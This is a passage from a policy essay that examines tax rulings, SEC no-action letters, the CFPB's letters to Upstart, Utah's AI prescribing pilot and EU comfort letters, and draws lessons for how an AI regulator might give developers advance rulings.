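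The companies that sought rulings may already have been the keenest to avoid tax. To reduce this bias, Huesecken and Overesch matched 70 of them with 303 similar companies on traits such as size, profitability, debt and research spending. The effect was still about 3.4 points. Matching cannot remove differences that don't appear in the accounts, such as a finance director's determination to cut the tax bill. The companies also set up new structures along with the rulings, and some might have done so without a ruling. Their own effect may therefore be smaller, but the rulings probably made companies much more willing to risk such structures.

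Li, Murphy and Lusch (2019), in *Tax Planning through Advanced Tax Rulings*, found no significant link between Luxembourg's rulings and tax risk, meaning uncertainty about a company's future tax. If the rulings had mainly provided certainty, as supporters would expect, they should have reduced this risk. Companies that had to disclose doubtful tax savings reported more of them after a ruling, perhaps because the ruling did not bind other countries.

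Together, the two studies suggest that the rulings did more to lower taxes than to reduce uncertainty, although the lack of a significant link doesn't prove that they had no effect on risk. An AI developer with a ruling from one country would likewise still be at risk in all the others.

### Why requests dried up

Lederman attributes the growth of Luxembourg's system to a cooperative tax office, advisers' trust in it, and secrecy. All three had changed by 2015. Kohl had retired in October 2013, and the leaks had made his rulings public. In January 2015 a committee began making the decisions under a new law, which limited rulings to five years and introduced a fee of €3,000 to €10,000. The tax authority also had to publish anonymous summaries. The finance minister had submitted the bill one day after the journalists sent him detailed questions, although officials had reportedly drafted the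 new rules that summer.

Luxembourg decided 539 requests for letter rulings in 2015 and 66 in 2022, and the share it turned down rose from 16% to 30%. Requests for pricing agreements fell from 398 in 2014 to three in 2017.

The decline had other causes besides the end of secrecy. EU countries began to exchange information about their rulings, the European Commission investigated several of Luxembourg's as possible illegal subsidies, and new EU rules targeted the trick with interest and dividends. Lederman considers the collapse "overdetermined". But the number of rulings in other EU countries stayed fairly steady, and Luxembourg applied the rules on interest and dividends only from 2019, after most of the decline. So the changes that affected Luxembourg in particular, including its new procedure and the Commission's investigations, probably mattered most.

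Most of the companies stayed in Luxembourg, which had 46,238 holding companies of the relevant kind in 2016 and 45,231 in 2019. This is a reason to doubt AI companies that say they will leave a country unless it gives them certainty in advance.

### Publication as a safeguard

Marian contrasts Luxembourg's secret approvals with the American practice of explaining rulings and publishing them without names. When an agency publishes its rulings, competitors can complain about favouritism and legislators can see how it interprets their law. Publication also makes the agency more cautious, which Givati's analysis counts as a disadvantage for applicants but which benefits everyone else.

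Luxembourg's summaries list the legal provisions and the purpose of each ruling, but they are not detailed enough to have this effect. Disclosure is also incomplete in the United States, where Congress made pricing agreements confidential in 1999, after the IRS had accepted that it would have to release edited versions.

Removing the applicant's name may not be enough to hide its identity, because so few companies develop the most advanced AI models that a description of a training run could easily identify one. Some technical details could also help attackers. An agency could publish the question, its reasoning and the facts that decided the answer, and withhold the rest. It should give the full text to every authority that has to honour the ruling, and to an outside auditor who can check whether the agency favours certain companies.

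### How much staff time certainty takes

An advance pricing agreement is a more elaborate kind of ruling. When one part of a multinational sells something to another, the price affects which country can tax the profit. Tax authorities want the price to match what independent companies would charge, but often there is no comparable sale, so the company and the IRS can negotiate a method for setting the price in advance. If the company keeps to the method, the IRS will not challenge its prices for several years. The IRS needs specialists and a great deal of confidential information to negotiate these agreements, as an agency does to evaluate an AI model.

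In 2025 the IRS lost staff from the office that negotiates these agreements. At the end of the year, 108 people handled them, including 63 team leaders and 30 economists (IRS, 2026). The table combines figures from Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Advance Pricing Agreement Backlog Grew After Departures* (2026) and PwC's *US APA report for 2025 highlights sustained demand amid a growing backlog* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 |
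|---|---|---|
| Staff | 126 | 108 |
| New applications | 169 | 178 |
| Agreements completed | 142 | 110 |
| Cases pending at the end of the year | 560 | 622 |
| Median time to complete an agreement | 33.5 months | 41.6 months |

Completed agreements fell by 23%, more than the 14% fall in staff. EY's *Annual APA report for 2025 indicates significant APA demand* (2026) also links the decline to cuts in staff and budget. Other factors may also have contributed. PwC mentions the long government shutdown and notes that fewer of the 2025 agreements were renewals, which are usually quicker. Most agreements also need the consent of another country's tax authority, so the IRS does not fully control the pace.

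Givati predicted in 2009 that applications would not grow significantly. They had stayed below about 120 a year until 2007 but reached 178 in 2025, so he seems to have been somewhat too pessimistic. Some large companies evidently want certainty even if they have to wait years for it.

In 2025, the IRS completed about one pricing agreement for each employee working on them. At that rate, the AI Office's 36 model evaluators could answer about 36 questions a year if they did nothing else. Most questions about the scope of an AI law are simpler than a pricing agreement, but a question about how a model behaves may not be. If the answer took three and a half years, the developer would have replaced the model several times. An AI agency should therefore limit binding rulings to questions it can answer mainly from documents, such as whether a product's purpose makes it high-risk.

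### When the agency cannot collect later

Tax authorities can tolerate low demand for rulings and long delays because they can usually collect the money later. If a taxpayer doesn't ask and gets the law wrong, an auditor may find the mistake and demand the tax with interest. An AI agency often can't repair the harm afterward. For example, nobody can recall all the copies of a model's weights once a developer has published them, and a fine does not undo an attack on a power grid.

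The IRS can let taxpayers decide whether to ask for a ruling, but an AI agency cannot always leave that choice to developers. The law should require a developer to notify the agency and wait for an answer before taking an irreversible step, such as publishing the weights of a highly capable model.

The agency should also promise less than the IRS does. A tax ruling can safely guarantee that the government will not demand more money for a particular transaction, but a government cannot reasonably promise to tolerate a danger that nobody knew about when it issued the ruling. A ruling on AI could guarantee that the agency will not fine a company for relying on it, while leaving the agency free to stop a product that turns out to be dangerous. Developers would find this less valuable than full protection, since the agency could still stop their product.

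Tax and AI rulings also differ in when the facts need checking. In the 1990s, Luxembourg explained that it normally had no need to investigate a company's account before ruling, because it could disregard the ruling if the account proved false. This is defensible for taxes, at least if someone checks later. But if a developer claims that an AI agent cannot escape, an AI agency would have to test the claim before ruling, because it would be reckless to rely on the developer's assurance.

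## SEC no-action letters and similar letters from other regulators

A tax authority normally has to stand by its rulings. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares and other investments, promises much less in its no-action letters, yet for decades companies have relied on them when making plans. An AI agency may therefore be able to give developers useful answers without binding itself.

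### How a no-action letter works

A company that isn't sure whether a plan would break securities law can describe the plan to the SEC's staff and ask for a letter. The SEC's *Division of Trading and Markets No-Action, Exemptive, and Interpretive Letters* encourages applicants to research the law, including earlier letters, and to send in what they find. If the staff agree, they reply that they would not recommend enforcement, though the SEC warns that they may change their position later.

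The SEC publishes both the requests and its replies, under a regulation available in eCFR's *Publication of interpretative, no-action and certain exemption letters and other written communications*. An applicant can ask it to delay publication for up to 120 days, to keep a business plan private in the meantime.

In 1970 ACUS, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, called the SEC's no-action letter process "an outstanding example of administrative accessibility and pragmatism". It was reviewing letters to shareholders who had asked whether they could sell unregistered stock. SEC staff can answer such questions without a vote of the commissioners because the staff speak only for themselves.

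### The Cracker Barrel letter

In 1991 the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel announced that it would no longer employ gay people and fired several. After protests it dropped the policy but did not rehire the workers. A New York City pension fund that owned shares in the company then asked it to hold a shareholder vote on banning such discrimination. An SEC rule requires companies to put shareholders' proposals on the ballot unless an exception applies. One exception covers "ordinary business operations", and in October 1992 the SEC's staff told Cracker Barrel that they would not object if it used this exception to leave the proposal out.

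The staff also announced a change of policy in the same letter. Since 1976 the SEC had said that companies could not use the exception to exclude proposals with significant policy implications. The staff had found this hard to apply to employment. From then on, they would treat proposals about a company's general workforce as ordinary business, even those that raised a social issue.

The pension fund and two other investors sued the SEC for changing a rule without asking for public comments. A trial court agreed with them, but the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision in *New York City Employees' Retirement System v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1995). The appeals court reasoned that the SEC could still take action against Cracker Barrel, shareholders could still sue the company, and a judge could still disagree with the staff. The court wrote that no-action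 letters "bind no one", so the staff had not changed any rule and did not need to ask for comments.

The court's reasoning understates the letter's effect. Any company that received a similar proposal now knew that the staff would not object if it left the proposal out, and a shareholder who disagreed would have to pay for a lawsuit. The SEC kept the policy until 1998.

### How letters to one applicant become rules for others

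The SEC sometimes lets companies rely on a no-action letter sent to another company if their circumstances are substantially similar. Lawyers also study the published letters to predict what the staff will accept. Lockhart's *SEC No-Action Letters* describes how staff could make policy through these letters with little or no review by the commissioners or the courts.

Judges add to the effect of no-action letters when they rely on them without analyzing the law themselves. The Second Circuit thought that courts almost always did their own analysis, even when they agreed with a letter. But Nagy (1998), in *Judicial Reliance on Regulatory Interpretations in SEC No-Action Letters*, found that many courts accepted the letters as definitive without independent analysis. Both may be right, because the Second Circuit was discussing lawsuits over shareholder proposals, while Nagy looked at securities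 law more widely. Nagy argues that courts should examine a letter's reasoning before relying on it.

A letter can stay in use for decades. The SEC's *Modified or Withdrawn Staff Statements* lists a 1976 letter to A.R. Schmeidler & Co. about advertising that the staff withdrew in November 2022. Such letters officially have no legal force, but companies rely on them because the SEC has rarely if ever punished a company that followed its letter.

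A new AI agency would have no such record, so developers would probably trust its first letters less, but they would still read them closely. If the agency told one developer that its in-house agents were exempt, the others would within days plan on the same answer. The agency should therefore ask for public comments before it adopts a new general position in a letter, even if the law doesn't require it to.

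### What happened when the SEC stopped answering

On 17 November 2025, SEC staff announced that they would stop judging nearly all company requests to exclude shareholder proposals. They cited the large amount of guidance already available and a shortage of resources after a government shutdown, according to Zepralka, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Proxy Season*. A company could still get a letter saying that the staff did not object, but the staff would rely solely on the company's statement that it had a reasonable basis for the exclusion.

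These letters were almost worthless as a check. Zepralka and colleagues counted about 191 notices that companies had filed. The staff had replied "no objection" to 158 and refused none. Another 15 had asked for no reply, and the companies withdrew the other 18. This record resembles Luxembourg's tax approvals more than the SEC's own earlier practice.

Morrison (2026), in *2026 No-Action and Shareholder Proposal Exclusion Season in Review*, gives figures for the whole season, which ran from July to June:

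| | 2025 season | 2026 season |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that shareholders submitted | 864 | 726 |
| Share that companies tried to exclude | 39% | 30% |
| Proposals that companies excluded | 192 | 174 |
| Excluded proposals as a share of all proposals | 22% | 24% |

Companies tried to exclude proposals less often once nobody was checking, although many people had expected them to exclude far more. Morrison found that requests and notices fell by about 37%. Cooley's *Proxy Season Recap* (2026), which counts only from November, found a fall of 53%. Companies apparently worried more about lawsuits when they had no staff letter to cite.

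But the companies that did try succeeded more often. They excluded a little over half of the proposals they challenged in 2025 and more than three quarters in 2026, most likely because the staff had stopped turning down requests. The staff's withdrawal discouraged some weak attempts and allowed others to succeed, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Some companies also seem to have followed the rule more carefully when the shareholder could enforce it. Holt, Purcell and Zagoroff (2026), in *Tracking Shareholder Proposals and Company Exclusions*, found that the share of exclusion notices aimed at asset managers, pension funds and mission-driven investors fell by more than half. The share aimed at John Chevedden, an individual who submits many proposals, nearly doubled. Most individuals, unlike pension funds, can't afford to sue.

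Only six lawsuits followed the 174 exclusions, but there had been fewer than 30 such lawsuits in the previous 50 years, according to Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* (2026). Three companies settled. AT&T and PepsiCo put the proposals to a vote, and Axon agreed to publish its political spending. In the other three cases, a judge ordered BJ's Wholesale Club to include a proposal on deforestation, while judges declined to order UnitedHealth and Chubb to include the proposals they had excluded. All three rulings depended on the "ordinary business" exception, the one Cracker Barrel had used, and none was final, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Rule 14a-8 Litigation Update* (2026).

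Investors hardly punished the companies either. Morrison cites a review by the law firm Skadden, which found that the vast majority of the directors responsible for governance at these companies still won more than 90% of the vote.

SEC Chairman Paul Atkins compared the change to taking the training wheels off a bicycle and said that companies and shareholders could "pedal just fine on their own", as quoted in Intelligize's *Look, No Hands* (2026). The low number of lawsuits gives him some support, but it doesn't show that the 174 exclusions were lawful. Companies could also look up decades of SEC letters on almost any kind of proposal, while AI developers would have no earlier answers to consult if an AI agency refused to answer questions.

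In August 2026 the staff stopped sending even the "no objection" letters, as the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026) explains. A month later, the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) proposed to abolish the rule on shareholder proposals, arguing that the agency had never had the authority to make it. Two investor groups are suing the SEC for withdrawing without first taking public comment, much the same complaint that failed in the Cracker Barrel case.

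### Letters on crypto tokens

The SEC's letters on crypto tokens answer a question about the scope of its rules. If a token is a security, its seller has to register the sale or find an exemption, and if it isn't, most of the SEC's rules don't apply. Under a Supreme Court test from 1946, whether a token is a security depends largely on whether people put money into a common enterprise and expect to profit from others' work.

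The staff issued their first letter on this question in April 2019, to TurnKey Jet, a company that wanted to sell tokens for charter flights. Each token would always cost one dollar, customers could use it for flights immediately, and they could not move it outside the company's own system. TurnKey also promised not to use money from token sales to build that system. Because buyers could not expect to profit from the tokens, the staff agreed that the company could sell them without registration.

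Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner, complained the next month that the answer was too obvious. The token worked much like a gift card, and she feared that a formal letter about it would make people think securities law covered more than it does. TurnKey's lawyers had designed a product that fell just outside the rules, as opponents of advance rulings warn companies will do. In this case it did no harm, because the features they gave up were the ones that make a token a risky investment.

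The letters did little to improve compliance where it mattered most. Hundreds of companies sold tokens in 2017 and 2018, and hardly any obtained a letter. The messaging companies Telegram and Kik raised large sums without one, and the SEC sued both and won. This fits Givati's explanation of why few taxpayers request rulings, since a company with a doubtful plan has little to gain from requesting a letter.

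The staff later became more lenient. In September 2025 they gave a no-action letter to DoubleZero, which runs a data network and pays the people who supply its connections in tokens. Unlike TurnKey's, these tokens could trade at a changing price. DoubleZero's lawyers argued that the recipients earned the tokens through their own work and were not investing in anyone else's. The argument is reasonable, but the SEC's leadership had also changed and was much friendlier to crypto. A company that stayed out of the market in 2019 because of the staff's caution might have received a different answer six years later under the same law.

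### The letter to Upstart

The closest precedent for AI comes from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the American agency for consumer lending. In September 2017 it issued its first no-action letter to Upstart, whose machine-learning model helps banks decide whom to lend to and at what interest rate. Besides credit history, the model uses information such as an applicant's education and employment. By 2020 it had more than 800 variables.

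Upstart knew that the law against discrimination in lending applied to it but was less sure how to comply. A lender can break this law unintentionally if its model rejects, say, Black applicants more often and a less discriminatory model would serve the lender's legitimate needs equally well. Upstart (2020) explained in its application for a second letter that regulators expected lenders to test for this but had never said what results would be unacceptable for an AI model.

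The bureau promised little at first. In the 2017 letter, staff wrote that they had "no present intention" of recommending action against Upstart's model for discrimination (CFPB, 2017). The letter ran for three years but did not bind the bureau, and staff could revoke it at any time, for instance if Upstart altered the product. In return, Upstart followed a confidential compliance plan and sent the bureau data every quarter.

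The second letter, from November 2020, gave Upstart more protection. The bureau itself now undertook not to act against the company over discrimination for another three years, unless it ended the letter first. It also asked for more. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues new no-action letter to Upstart* (2020), Upstart had to:

- tell the bureau about significant changes to the model before making them;
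- test regularly whether the model disadvantaged particular groups and how accurate it was for each;
- look for less discriminatory models that would still meet its business needs;
- give the bureau technical documents and access to the code it used to carry out the plan.

An AI agency could adopt most of this list. Few supervisors see a working model in such detail, and Upstart volunteered the information because it wanted the letter.

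### Upstart's results

The CFPB's *An update on credit access and the Bureau’s first No-Action Letter* reported some of the results in 2019. Upstart had compared its model with a hypothetical traditional one that used neither machine learning nor unusual data. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants, and the average interest rate on approved loans was 16% lower. Approvals were also higher for every race, ethnic group and sex that Upstart tested. The company found no disparities large enough to require further analysis under its compliance plan.

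Upstart produced these figures itself, and the bureau did not repeat the analysis. Upstart also built the traditional model used for comparison. The results are encouraging about access to credit, but they are weak evidence that Upstart obeyed the law, because a model can approve more people in every group than the traditional model did and still discriminate between the groups.

Outsiders examined that question more closely. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, a campaign group, reported that Upstart charged graduates of historically Black colleges more than similar applicants from other colleges. Upstart disputed this, but agreed with the group and a civil rights organisation to let a law firm, Relman Colfax, examine the model independently. In its final report on three years of work, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the firm found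 no sign that individual variables were standing in for race or sex. It also found that the model turned down Black applicants significantly more often, which is common in credit models and doesn't by itself break the law.

The monitor also identified another version of the model that would probably have met Upstart's needs with smaller disparities. But Relman Colfax reported that Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor could only recommend using the same method on later versions. Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations and improved its testing. They never agreed on how close a fairer model's accuracy had to be to the original's before Upstart was obliged to use it. The monitor thought accuracy within the original's margin of uncertainty was enough, while Upstart thought this standard would make its models less accurate.

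That was the most important legal question about the model, and two no-action letters had not answered it. The bureau had agreed not to take action while the question was open, but Upstart still did not know how the law applied to the model.

### Why the letter ended

On 13 April 2022 Upstart told the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) that it intended to add a significant number of new variables. The CFPB wanted time to study them. Upstart wanted to be able to make changes promptly in volatile credit markets, according to Reg Report's *Bureau terminates lending firm’s ‘no action letter’ over fair lending laws* (2022). Upstart asked for its no-action letter to expire immediately, and the CFPB ended it on 8 June, eight weeks after the notice.

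The need to change the model was therefore the immediate cause, and the bureau's order gave it as the reason. Banking Dive reported that in May the bureau had also called its letters and its sandbox ineffective and said it would give them less emphasis. This may have made the letter easier to give up.

A three-year letter was awkward for Upstart because it would normally have to cover four or five major versions of the company's model. Upstart had released nine in the six years to 2020, or one about every eight months. Developers of advanced AI release new models faster than that. Once the letter ended, Upstart could change its model without waiting for the bureau, which suggests that it valued speed more than protection from a lawsuit.

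The case is better evidence about compliance than most. Upstart credited the bureau's staff with helping to refine its practices and said the process "has made us a better company". Its testing became more thorough, partly because of the campaigners and the monitor. Nobody compared Upstart with a similar lender that had no letter, so it is hard to tell how much difference the letter made.

A better letter would have listed the tests any new version had to pass, much as an FDA-approved change control plan does for a medical device. Upstart could then have added its variables as soon as the new version passed, and the bureau could have checked the results afterwards. Checking afterwards is acceptable for consumer loans because a lender can usually compensate an applicant it wrongly refused.

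### Utah's pilot with an AI prescriber

Utah has tried a more gradual kind of relief. A 2024 state law lets its AI office agree with a company to relax particular rules during a trial. One such trial began on 5 October 2026 and allows Nolla Health's AI system to prescribe acne treatments to new patients who have not seen a doctor. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes the conditions. The system can choose only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. A doctor must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. For patients 101 to 500, a doctor reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, a doctor reviews only a weekly sample.

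Upstart got its protection at the start and had to report along the way, whereas Nolla has to earn more freedom at each stage, which gives it a reason to get the early cases right. A doctor also reviews what Nolla's system did, which provides direct evidence about compliance. The trial has not run long enough to show whether the design works.

These patient numbers suit acne better than more serious conditions. If the system made a dangerous mistake with one patient in 100, there would be a 37% chance of no such mistakes among the first 100 patients, but less than a 1% chance of none among the first 500. At one patient in 1,000, the doctors would still have about a 61% chance of seeing none in 500. That rate is tolerable for a wrong skin cream but not for a fatal drug combination. Nolla should also have to restart the count whenever it significantly changes the model, because results from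 the first 500 patients would be weak evidence about a different version used on the next 5,000.

### The European Commission's notification system

From 1962 to 2004, the European Commission ran a far larger system of advance clearance. EU law bans agreements that restrict competition but exempts those whose benefits outweigh the harm. Only the Commission could exempt an individual agreement, and companies had to notify it of the agreement first. Once notified, it normally could not fine them for carrying out the agreement until it had decided the case.

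Companies therefore notified the Commission of almost every agreement that might conceivably need an exemption. By 1967 it had more than 37,000 cases, too many to decide individually. It dealt with the backlog partly by exempting whole categories, such as common kinds of exclusive distribution contract, so that companies with standard agreements no longer had to ask.

For most of the remaining notified cases, the European Commission sent comfort letters, in which officials wrote that they saw no reason to act and were closing the file. Like the SEC's letters, these did not bind courts. A national judge could still declare the company's contract void, and could not grant the exemption because only the Commission had that power. By the 1990s the Commission was closing more than nine in ten notified cases informally.

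The system did little to uncover illegal agreements. In a 1999 white paper that proposed abolishing it, the Commission reported that in 35 years it had prohibited only nine notified agreements that nobody had complained about. Companies that secretly fixed prices didn't notify the Commission, and its officials spent much of their time reading harmless contracts.

Since 1 May 2004 companies have had to judge for themselves, with the help of published guidelines, whether an agreement qualifies for the exemption. National authorities and courts can also apply the exemption. The Commission moved staff to cartel cases, and its cartel fines more than doubled from the first half of that decade to the second. Some of the increase came from other changes, including a better scheme for companies that confess and tougher rules on calculating fines. Higher fines also don't show whether more companies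 obeyed the law. But businesses kept making distribution and research agreements without individual clearance, so most of them evidently had not needed that clearance.

An AI agency could easily repeat the Commission's mistake of protecting developers from fines as soon as they file a request. That rule would create a long queue, and a developer with a risky product would gain from the delay. The agency should protect developers only after it has answered their requests.

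The Commission can still send guidance letters on new questions, but it seldom does. In July 2025 it issued two, one to carmakers that wanted to negotiate patent licences together and one on port operators' plan to cooperate in buying electric equipment.
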